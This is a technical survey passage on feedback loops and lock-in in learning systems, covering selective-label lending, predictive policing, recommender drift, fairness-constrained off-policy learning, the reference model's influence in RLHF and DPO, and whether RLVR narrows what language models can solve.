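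Wei asks when a lender should stop lending to a group whose members it cannot tell apart. Each repaid loan earns 1 − c and each default costs c, so the lender breaks even if a share c of borrowers repay. If the lender values later earnings less than earlier ones, the best policy is to lend until the results are bad enough and then stop forever. The repayment rate needed to continue starts below c and rises toward it as records accumulate. Wei's lender is therefore most lenient when it has the fewest records, which is when a pessimistic lender is strictest.

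For example, suppose c is 0.8 and a group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, so the next loan has an expected loss of 0.05. Twenty loans would lose about 1 in expectation and would usually reveal the true rate. If it is 90%, later loans would be worth about 8 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Lending at first is therefore worthwhile, but a pessimistic lender would never do it.

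Even this lender may permanently stop lending to a reliable group after a run of bad luck. Wei proves that a lender that maximizes its undiscounted average earnings over an unlimited future should never stop completely. Both results count only the lender's rewards from the loans it makes. They leave out any harm from a refusal that depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, because nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done.

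### Lock-in without pessimism

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how far a model can go wrong when a bank retrains it only on the applicants it approved. In their example, 90% of applicants have the feature x = −1 and 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θx)),

where θ lies between zero and some maximum. The bank approves everyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%.

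If the bank could see every applicant's outcome, retraining would set θ to zero, and the bank would approve everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the bank approves only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the largest θ allowed fits their records best, and retraining moves θ to that maximum instead of to zero. If the maximum is 5, the model would give the rejected 90% a repayment probability of 0.7%, although all of them would have repaid.

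The model in this example only fits the data it has. It subtracts no pessimistic penalty for uncertainty and isn't tied to an earlier model, and applicants don't react to its decisions. The example is extreme because the model has no constant term, so it cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. A higher prediction for one type of applicant therefore always means a lower one for the other.

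To limit the damage, Valdrighi and colleagues use the features of rejected applicants, which the bank does see. They assume that each applicant's chance of repaying lies between known limits l and u. For approved applicants they use the ordinary loss, and for rejected ones they use

loss if the applicant defaults + ln(exp(l × D) + exp(u × D)),

where D is the loss if the applicant repays minus the loss if the applicant defaults. This is always higher than the expected loss for any chance of repayment between l and u, so a model that keeps it low cannot do badly whichever chance is true.

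Applied to the two-point example, with a starting θ of 0.1, the method gives these results:

| Training data and loss | Prediction for x = 1 | Prediction for x = −1 | Applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 50% | 50% | None |
| Approved applicants only | 99.3% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Worst-case loss, limits 0 and 1 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 90% |
| Worst-case loss, limits 0.12 and 1 | 50% | 50% | None |

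If the bank knows nothing about the rejected applicants, using the worst-case loss prevents the false confidence, but the bank still rejects them. If it knows only that each of them has at least a 12% chance of repaying, it approves everyone.

Valdrighi and colleagues obtain tighter limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose approved applicants with a certain credit score repay 60% of the time, and the chance changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. An applicant who scores ten points lower then has between a 50% and a 70% chance of repaying. Applicants who are very different from anyone the bank has approved still get wide limits.

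They prove that for a common type of model, one worst-case update differs from the update with all outcomes by at most

(largest feature size ÷ curvature of the loss) × share rejected × average width of their limits.

If the bank rejects half its applicants, the last two factors multiply to 0.05 when the limits are 0.1 apart on average, and to 0.5 when the limits are 0 and 1. Over repeated updates, the gap between the model and the performatively stable one stays bounded if retraining with all outcomes would converge. The bound is the largest one-update gap divided by 1 − η, where η is the fraction of the distance to the stable model that remains after each round of such retraining. The proof does not show that the worst-case procedure itself converges.

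The team tested the worst-case method on a simulated lender based on FICO credit-score data. Each of 400 rounds had 100,000 applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 50%, and its decisions then raised or lowered applicants' credit scores. Training also penalized differences between the two groups' average scores. The worst-case method nearly matched the loss and group disparity of a learner that saw every outcome, and it came closer to the stable model than any competing method. The limits for rejected applicants narrowed to about 0.08.

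Using the approved applicants from the last three rounds instead of just the last one barely helped, because those rounds had left out mostly the same people. A method that divides by each applicant's chance of approval diverged. Under a fixed cutoff, that chance is zero for everyone below it, which violates the method's main assumption.

The worst-case method requires a value for how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and data on approved applicants alone are not enough to determine it. The table shows how wrong values affected the result. Distance is the difference between the final model's coefficients and the stable model's.

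| Assumed maximum rate of change | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287, estimated from 2,000 randomly approved applicants | 0.363 | 0.337 |

The low value worked best here, but it removes the guarantee because the true chance may fall outside the limits. Estimating the rate from data required the bank to approve some people at random, which a strict cutoff does not allow.

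### Policing and recommendations

In lending, a group suffers because nobody collects data on it, but a neighborhood can also suffer because police collect too much. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that send officers where past records show crime and then retrain on the crimes those officers discover. It uses a mathematical model to explain how police can repeatedly return to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

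The model works like an urn with balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. The color of a ball drawn at random determines where the police go, and if they discover a crime, another ball of that color goes into the urn. Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for the north and 40 for the south, and a patrol is equally likely to discover a crime in either. The north's expected share of patrols then stays at 60%, because patrols there are expected to produce 60% of the new records. If crime is even slightly more common in the north, the north's share of patrols approaches 100%.

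This loop can also occur without pessimism, but pessimism would speed it up. Suppose that in each of the two neighborhoods, half of all patrols discover a crime, and that each neighborhood's score is its discovery rate minus 1/√n, where n is the number of patrols sent there. After 60 patrols in the north and 40 in the south, the scores would be 0.37 and 0.34. A system that always chose the higher score would send every later patrol north.

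Wei notes that importance sampling can correct the loop by dividing the crimes discovered in each neighborhood by the chance of a patrol there. In 100 patrols, the police would discover about 30 crimes in the north and 20 in the south. Dividing by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 50 for each, which correctly shows equal crime. The correction fails for a neighborhood that police never visit.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using crime records from 2019 and 2020, to compare the predictive system PredPol with methods that send police to recent or long-standing hot spots. All of them produced such feedback loops and racial bias. When all crime records were included, however, police mostly concentrated in White neighborhoods, especially downtown. PredPol amplified bias faster than the hot-spot methods but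 was fairer and more accurate on average. A system with a feedback loop can therefore be better than the practice it replaces, and the direction of its bias depends on the city and the records.

Recommendation systems can also change the outcomes they learn from. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rose by up to 0.01 after a click and fell by up to 0.01 when the user saw the item without clicking. They compared two learning algorithms with a system that always knew the user's interests and one that recommended at random. Each system ran for 2,000 steps, 30 times per setting. The user's interests kept drifting further from their starting point under all four systems, even when the team added random noise to them.

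Occasional resets limited the drift. In runs of up to 5,000 steps, the user sometimes lost interest in an item, and their interest was reset to a new random level. By the paper's formula, a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step holds average growth to about 0.5. Without resets, a user who clicked every time would gain about 10 in 2,000 steps.

The study has no groups of users, so it provides no direct evidence about bias against one. It is also weak evidence that learning algorithms cause such loops, because random recommendations produced one too, though it grew more slowly. But it shows why random choices cannot always undo an incumbent's influence. If people's interests respond to what they see, even a well-designed experiment measures tastes that earlier recommendations helped shape.

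### What fairness constraints can and cannot do

A fairness constraint limits how differently a learner may treat groups. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) distinguishes action fairness from value fairness. Action fairness requires decisions to be independent of group membership. Hiding group membership from the learner isn't enough, because other features can stand in for it. Value fairness concerns the results of decisions, and might require that groups benefit about equally or that the worst-off group does as well as possible.

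Optimizing the average reward can widen a gap between groups. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, analyzed 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to collect prescriptions. The action was which of 12 times to send the message.

| Policy | Women's response rate | Men's response rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Optimized without a constraint | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
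| Optimized with a constraint | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

The constrained method sets a maximum gap and gives more weight to the group with lower rewards whenever the estimated gap exceeds that limit. Women lost one point under this method, and men gained two. On a student dataset, unconstrained training raised the gap between students with more and less educated parents from 0.021 to 0.138. The constraint reduced it to 0.049 without lowering the average reward. Optimization can also narrow a gap, as in one test with a skewed incumbent, where it fell from 0.131 to 0.072.

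Caution about fairness can reduce reward. RobinHood, an older method, optimizes reward only when there is high confidence that the fairness gap is within the limit. On a drug-use dataset with a limit of 0.03, its average reward was 0.137, compared with 0.526 for unconstrained training and about 0.25 for choosing at random.

All the incumbents in these tests gave each group every option some of the time or, for the reminders, approximated random choice. Guo and colleagues estimate rewards in each group by starting with a prediction and correcting it with

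(π(a) ÷ b(a)) × (actual reward − predicted reward),

where π(a) and b(a) are the new policy's and the incumbent's probabilities for the recorded action. If the incumbent never gave a treatment to a group, no record from that group can correct the prediction for it. Frauen and colleagues likewise assume positivity, which fails in that case.

Suppose, then, that the new treatment raises recovery from 60% to 70% in the east, but nobody in the west has ever received it. A constraint that limits the gap in results to five points has two possible effects:

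- If the learner won't use the treatment in the west, it can meet the limit by giving it to only half the patients in the east. Recovery there falls to 65%, and the west gains nothing.
- If the learner predicts from the eastern records that the treatment will help the west equally, it gives the treatment to everyone and estimates a gap of zero. The western records cannot show whether that is true.

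Action fairness, by contrast, forces the learner to make the same choice for both areas. With the original 400 and 16 records, the pessimistic scores were 0.05 in the east and −0.15 in the west. Their population-weighted average is positive only if the east has more than three-quarters of the patients. If it does, everyone gets the treatment and records of its use in the west start to accumulate; otherwise, nobody gets it. The constraint can break the lock-in, but only by giving patients in the west a treatment for which there is little evidence in their area.

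If a bank approved equal shares of applicants from each group, it would gain repayment records for a group it used to reject. But if it approved that group's highest-scoring applicants first, it would still know little about whether the rest would repay.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried a different kind of constraint in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, using records from Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Care teams chose among nine actions, such as a phone call, a home visit or no contact. The method estimates each patient's risk of harm and sets a separate safety threshold for each group, so that about the same share of situations in every group counts as safe. It then learns to imitate what care teams did in the situations counted as safe.

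The safe share was nearly equal across racial groups, between 87.5% and 88.1%. But the policy's estimated value was −0.165941, almost identical to the −0.165938 from imitating all the records. Basu and colleagues attribute this similarity partly to rare harms and deliberately simple estimates, and partly to policies that mostly follow the original decisions. If care teams seldom visited patients from one group at home, a policy that imitates them will seldom recommend home visits for that group. If harm to that group often went unrecorded, its patients will also look safer than they are. Basu and colleagues state that the method "cannot repair upstream data bias". If a group has fewer than 200 records for setting its threshold, the method uses the common one, so the groups with the least data get no adjustment.

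## How the reference model shapes training on human preferences

Language model developers use the same kind of closeness penalty that can keep the clinic on treatment A. The language model is the policy, a user's prompt is the state, and an answer is the action. The *reference model*, which is the model that preference training starts from, corresponds to the clinic's doctors.

The standard method for training on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps, which developers can repeat. People compare the model's answers, the developer trains a second network to imitate their judgments, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well with that network.

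The second network is the *reward model*. It gives each answer a number, its reward, and the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links rewards to choices:

chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward 2 − reward 1)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, its reward should exceed the second's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Finally, the developer maximizes the average reward minus the same KL penalty as in the clinic, with β in place of λ.

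### Why developers add the penalty

The reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers that the reference model gave, so it is prone to extrapolation error on text very different from those answers. Reinforcement learning favors answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how, as training moves a model away from its reference, the reward model's score typically keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

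The penalty also preserves some variety in the model's answers. Without it, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. If 51% of people preferred an answer recommending tea and 49% preferred one recommending coffee, that policy would recommend tea every time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β), as in the clinic. A developer can therefore work backward from any policy to the rewards for which it would be best:

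implied reward = β × ln(model's probability ÷ reference model's probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers. DPO adjusts the language model until the implied rewards fit people's choices. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implied reward is undefined for an answer the reference model never gives and unreliable for one it rarely gives.

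### How the reference model's odds carry over

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. People prefer the first by 70 to 30, but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by that of the other answer, so the reference odds are 1 to 99. Reweighting gives

final odds = reference odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β).

With β = 1, the last factor is 70/30, or about 2.33, and the trained model gives the preferred answer 2.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 2.33 to the tenth power, or about 4,800, and the model gives the preferred answer 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other reference models.

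| Reference model's share for the preferred answer | Final share, β = 1 | Final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 32% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 98% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

Neither setting of β reproduces the 70% split in the 1% row. With β = 1, the model largely keeps the reference model's preference. With β = 0.1, it reverses that preference but collapses onto the majority answer, so the answer that 30% of people favor appears only 2% of the time. This collapse also happens in the 50% row, so it doesn't require a biased reference model.

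The two problems can produce the same output shares. A reference share of 95% with β = 1 would also end at about 98%. A different reference model would help in that case, but a model that has collapsed onto the majority needs more variety.

Adjusting β cannot fix both problems. A β of about 0.156 would give 70% in the example, but 99.6% on a prompt where the reference model is evenly split. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers cannot freely raise β to prevent collapse, because a high β keeps the model close to the original model, which fits people's preferences less well.

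### Matching people's preferences

This analysis goes back to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model. The table also assumes a perfect reward model. Standard RLHF reproduces people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equally often, which no trained language model does.

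They use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two answers almost all the probability and the trained model almost never gives the other, whatever people prefer. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for the opposite of inheritance, when training has no penalty and the model reflects only the majority's preferences.

Reference models often seem to give one answer in a pair a much higher probability than the other. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and compared their probabilities under two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability under the reference model, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Differences in length may explain this. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's probability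 is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If one answer has 20 more tokens than another and each token has a probability of 50%, the longer answer is about a million times less likely.

Xiao and colleagues also show that other measures of distance do not remove the bias. One alternative is *forward* KL, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the new model's. With the formula in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), the preferred answer in the example would get a probability of 5% with β = 1 and 88% with β = 0.1. Even with an evenly split reference model and β = 1, it would get 68% instead of 70%.

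Their proposed cure, *preference matching*, replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. The developer maximizes the average of

reward − ln(model's probability of the answer).

Each answer's probability is then proportional to exp(reward), which gives exactly 70% in the example. But this objective also gives some probability to every nonsensical string of text, and these vastly outnumber sensible answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

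The practical version therefore brings the reference model back. Answers whose reference probability is above a cutoff get the bonus for variety, and the rest keep the KL penalty. In the example, the preferred answer would reach 70% with a cutoff of 0.5%, but it would fall below a cutoff of 5% and stay at 2.3%. Like a support constraint, the cutoff denies an answer the bonus because the incumbent seldom gave it, even if people clearly prefer it.

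Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, again as a KL divergence. The practical version reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B with a penalty strength of β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B with β = 0.1, reductions of about 29% and 41%. With the penalty strengths swapped, the largest reductions were about 13% and 24%. In the 29% case, Llama's answers also became more than twice as long. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match on pairs of answers did not make the output more varied overall.

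Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the problem to the double role of β. It determines both how strongly the reference model pulls and how sharply the trained model favors the majority. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preference odds to the 10th or even the 100th power. Soft preference learning, their alternative, keeps β for the pull and adds a separate setting α for variety:

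final odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α).

If α equals β, this is standard RLHF. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the preferred answer in the example gets 60%, or 70% if the reference model is evenly split. The reference model still has some influence, but the result is much closer to what people prefer.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, another small language model. The method produced more varied answers than DPO, with less loss of quality than the usual remedy of making each token more random. But it worked best with α somewhere between β and 1, rather than at full proportionality. One possible reason is noise in the data. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that favoring the majority can correct some of their mistakes.

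Whether 70% is the right target depends on why people disagree, but 2.3% is wrong either way. If the question has a correct answer and 70% of people recognize it, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 70%. If people disagree about values, a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time almost never gives the minority's view.

The split also depends on which raters the developer chooses. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters for their agreement with its researchers, and that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi. A model that matched its raters perfectly would still reproduce the effects of that selection, and changing the reference model would not remove them.

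### Choosing another reference model

Using several reference models can weaken the influence of any one of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted sum, with one term for each reference model. A weighted geometric mean of the reference models replaces the single reference model in the formula. If one reference model gives the preferred answer 1% of the time, another gives it 50% of the time, and they have equal weights, the combined reference gives it about 9% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model then gives the preferred answer 19% of the time, compared with 2.3% if only the first reference model is used.

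Combining several reference models with a geometric mean softens the habits of any one model, but it rules out every answer that even one of them never gives, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Adding another reference model can therefore remove possible answers but never add any. An ordinary average would keep every answer that at least one model gives.

The choice of reference model also matters when developers want a small, cheap model. They often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called *distillation*, and then train the small model on preferences. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for training the larger model on preferences first and distilling it afterward, because distillation tends to remove rare behaviors. If a rare behavior is desirable, the distilled model will seldom produce it for people to judge,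 and the penalty for departing from the reference model will discourage it when it does appear.

In a test on artificial data with eight clusters, one of which earned the reward, the larger model could represent six clusters and the distilled one three or four. Training the larger model before distilling it led to higher rewards and more consistent results over 20 runs than distilling first. Longer training did not make up for distilling first.

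The result also held for SmolLM2, a family of small language models, but that test is weaker evidence about rare behavior. The reward came from a model that favored common sentences, so a high score did not require recovering a rare one. The two reference models also differed in size (360 million and 135 million parameters), so the larger one may have done better for reasons other than its wider range of behavior.

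In DPO, the reference model also affects the size of the updates. A comparison changes the model less when the implied rewards already favor the preferred answer more strongly. Cha and Cho warn that learning can almost stop when the reference model rarely gives the preferred answer. In the 1% example, by the time the model gives both answers equally often, another comparison favoring the same answer has 2% of its initial effect if β = 1, but 77% if β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the effect would fall to 2% only if the reference odds were about one in 10^20, which is possible for long answers.

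Developers can also remove the reference model from the objective. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural reaction to the problem and gives the example of SimPO, which trains on the model's own probabilities. This takes the reference odds out of the target, but it also removes the penalty's protection against unfamiliar text.

Another option is to replace the reference model after every round with the latest trained model. This is what eventually let B overtake A in the clinic. In the example with β = 1, the preferred answer becomes more common than the other in the sixth round. After ten rounds its share is 98%, the same as after a single round with β = 0.1. If training continues, the model eventually gives almost only the answer that the majority prefers.

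### When fresh feedback misses the better answer

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the rewards. In *online DPO*, people keep supplying new information about the rewards. In each round, the current model gives two answers, a person picks one, and DPO retrains the model on all the comparisons so far. This is passive exploration, because each new comparison includes only answers that the current model happens to produce.

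Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can miss a better answer for a very long time. Their example has one answer with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2, so people prefer the better one about 62% of the time. The reference model gives the better answer with probability exp(−1/(8β)). The proof follows what happens in a typical round:

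1. The model gives the worse answer twice.
2. The person compares two identical answers, which provides no information about the better one.
3. All permitted policies fit this comparison equally well, so DPO can return the reference model unchanged.
4. The next round starts from the same model.

If β is below about 0.087, there is roughly a 37% chance that this continues for

½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

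That is about 6 rounds for β = 0.05, 260 for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. Throughout those rounds, the model falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8, even after the KL penalty. People give new feedback in every round, but none of it concerns the answer the model needs to learn about. Xie and colleagues propose XPO, a method that adds a bonus for exploration.

The third step assumes that DPO keeps the reference model, even though the data do not favor it over other policies. This assumption is reasonable when training starts from the reference model, because identical answers provide no reason to change it.

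In the proof, the better answer is hard to find because the reference model's probability for it shrinks along with β. A small β alone would not have this effect. If the probability were fixed at 1%, the answer would appear after about 50 rounds on average for any β, as long as the model had not changed. A small β matters because it makes the best policy very different from the reference model. With β = 0.01, the best policy gives the better answer almost every time, while the reference model gives it about once in 270,000 tries.

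Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In each round of their method, one answer comes from the current model and the other from the reference model. The developer uses the estimated preferences directly, without an exploration bonus or pessimism. They prove that the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

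The proof relies on the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy never gives an answer more than exp(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. The reference model must therefore sometimes produce any answer that the best policy gives often, and people will eventually see it. This can take a long time, because the bound on the shortfall also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1, 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 10^43 for β = 0.01. The two results are therefore compatible. Ordinary sampling works well if the penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference model, but it may take impractically long if it doesn't.

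### When people also learn from the model

Online DPO treats people's preferences as fixed, but what a model tells people may change their views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model learns from its users and the users learn from the model. In the paper, "lock-in" means that a belief becomes dominant and persistent in a population, even if it is false.

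In their mathematical model, every user repeatedly measures the same unknown quantity, with some error. The language model combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to all of them. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the model earlier. They become more confident, pass on their stronger beliefs, and the loop starts again. The population settles on a false belief if

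number of users × model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model > 1.

A trust of 0.2 means giving someone's stated belief a fifth of the weight that its claimed precision would justify. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 4. Old evidence returns with four times its weight after each pass through the model, and the errors in early measurements outweigh later measurements. With a trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product is 0.25, so the repeated evidence fades and the users approach the truth. A large number of users does not guarantee lock-in, because people may give less weight to a summary of many opinions than to a conversation with a friend.

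This lock-in comes from double-counted evidence, not from a conservative update rule. No penalty ties the language model to a reference model, and the users keep measuring the true quantity, whereas the clinic fails to learn about B because it stops collecting results. A rule that made the language model learn less from its users could even prevent this kind of lock-in by bringing the product below 1.

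Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, which was given all their opinions. On every topic, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average on one topic moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. However, the agents were instructed how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topics. Tendencies shared by all the agents because they ran on the same model may also have contributed to the agreement.

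The team analyzed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, which is high if two randomly chosen concepts share only a very broad category. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Result in the main analysis |
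|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5-turbo conversations | Diversity rose |
| Change in the trend at three switches to a new model version | Downward each time |
| Effect of version switches on the most active users | Downward, but not statistically significant |

The third test is the most informative, because most other influences on users change gradually, not on the day of a switch. Its results varied somewhat with the measure of diversity. For the most active users, all six combinations of measures and data that the team tried showed a decline, but only two were statistically significant.

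Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they could not rule out other causes. They also assume that the new versions had trained on data from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which they cannot confirm from the conversations. The range of concepts in messages may also have narrowed because people changed what they use a chatbot for, without any change in what they believe.

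## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their starting behavior

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers without human judges. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The model learns only from its own solutions, which raises the question of whether training can take it beyond what it could already do. Online DPO raises the same question, because it can miss a better answer that the model seldom gives.

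Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

chance of solving it within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the model's chance of solving each one as follows:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
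| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Accuracy on a single attempt more than quadruples, but the trained model can no longer solve problem 2. The change helps someone who asks for one answer but hurts someone who can check hundreds of attempts and keep one that works. It also hurts a developer who wants to train the model further, because the model no longer produces any successes on problem 2 to learn from.

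### The penalty and the sampling

Developers often add the KL penalty from preference training to RLVR. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy under this penalty raises a 1% chance of success to 99.6%, but raises a one-in-a-million chance to only 2.2%. The penalty therefore limits improvement on problems that the model almost never solves. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that this best policy raises the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor. It therefore never lowers pass@k, so the penalty alone cannot explain drops in pass@k.

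Learning from its own samples also constrains a model, even when a developer removes the penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, compares several of the model's solutions to the same problem. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one solution in four is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58, so training makes the correct one more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, they score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.4% of groups of four contain a correct solution.

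Even frequent successes can lead a model in the wrong direction. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze training without any KL penalty. Their idealized model solves a problem in several steps and chooses one of a fixed set of operations at each step. Training makes an operation more likely if

chance of success when the model chooses it ÷ chance of success when it doesn't

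is greater than 1. Suppose the correct first step leads to a correct answer only 10% of the time, because the model usually bungles the second step, while guessing works 30% of the time. Training then teaches the model to guess. If the model were good enough at the second step to succeed 90% of the time, training would favor the correct first step instead. Barzilai and colleagues prove that when correct steps have this kind of advantage, the model learns the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Without that advantage, training can settle on a worse sequence, and in some cases the quality of the starting model decides which of these happens.

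### Questions gained and lost

A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so nearly every correct solution is technically in its support. Wu and colleagues therefore measure *empirical support*, the set of questions that a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts, and compare it question by question before and after training. The October 2026 version of their paper includes ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, a KL penalty and periodic changes of reference model. The main comparisons allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question.

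| Questions | Mathematics | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before and after training | 1,349 | 1,039 | 2,388 |
| Gained | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Lost | 62 | 113 | 175 |
| Solved neither before nor after | 127 | 666 | 793 |

After training, the model could no longer solve about 7% of the questions it could solve before. Some changes are due to chance, because even two runs of the same model would solve slightly different questions, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. All eight models in the study lost more questions than they gained, though the difference was not always large enough to rule out chance. For example, a version of Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 23 of the 39 changes would be losses about 17% of the time.

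Reinforcement learning made the models much more reliable. ProRL-1.5B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, although the original and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% of problems on the first attempt and the original model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the original model had solved 40% and the trained model 30%. On larger graph-coloring puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts. It solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within eight, while the original model solved none on the first attempt and 90% within 4,096.

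Pass@k is harder to interpret when the number of attempts is very large, because the checker usually checks only the final answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. A model whose answers vary more will also make more lucky guesses, and Wu and colleagues found that training made final answers less varied in every comparison. The starting model may therefore have solved some of the 175 lost questions only by guessing. A lost question also doesn't prove that the trained model can never solve it, since a success rate of up to about one in 2,700 is still plausible after 8,192 failures.

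A comparison with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, suggests that losses are not inevitable. The team trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows questions gained and lost with 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning: gained, lost | DAPO: gained, lost |
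|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 49, 25 | 25, 61 |
| Minerva | 28, 18 | 12, 34 |
| MATH-500 | 15, 2 | 6, 12 |

DAPO scored higher than the fine-tuned model on the first attempt, both on Minerva (40.8% compared with 36.0%) and on MATH-500 (85.0% compared with 78.2%). The fine-tuned model was trained on written solutions that it might never have produced itself, which is consistent with sampling being the constraint. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate sampling as the cause.

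### Why training loses answers

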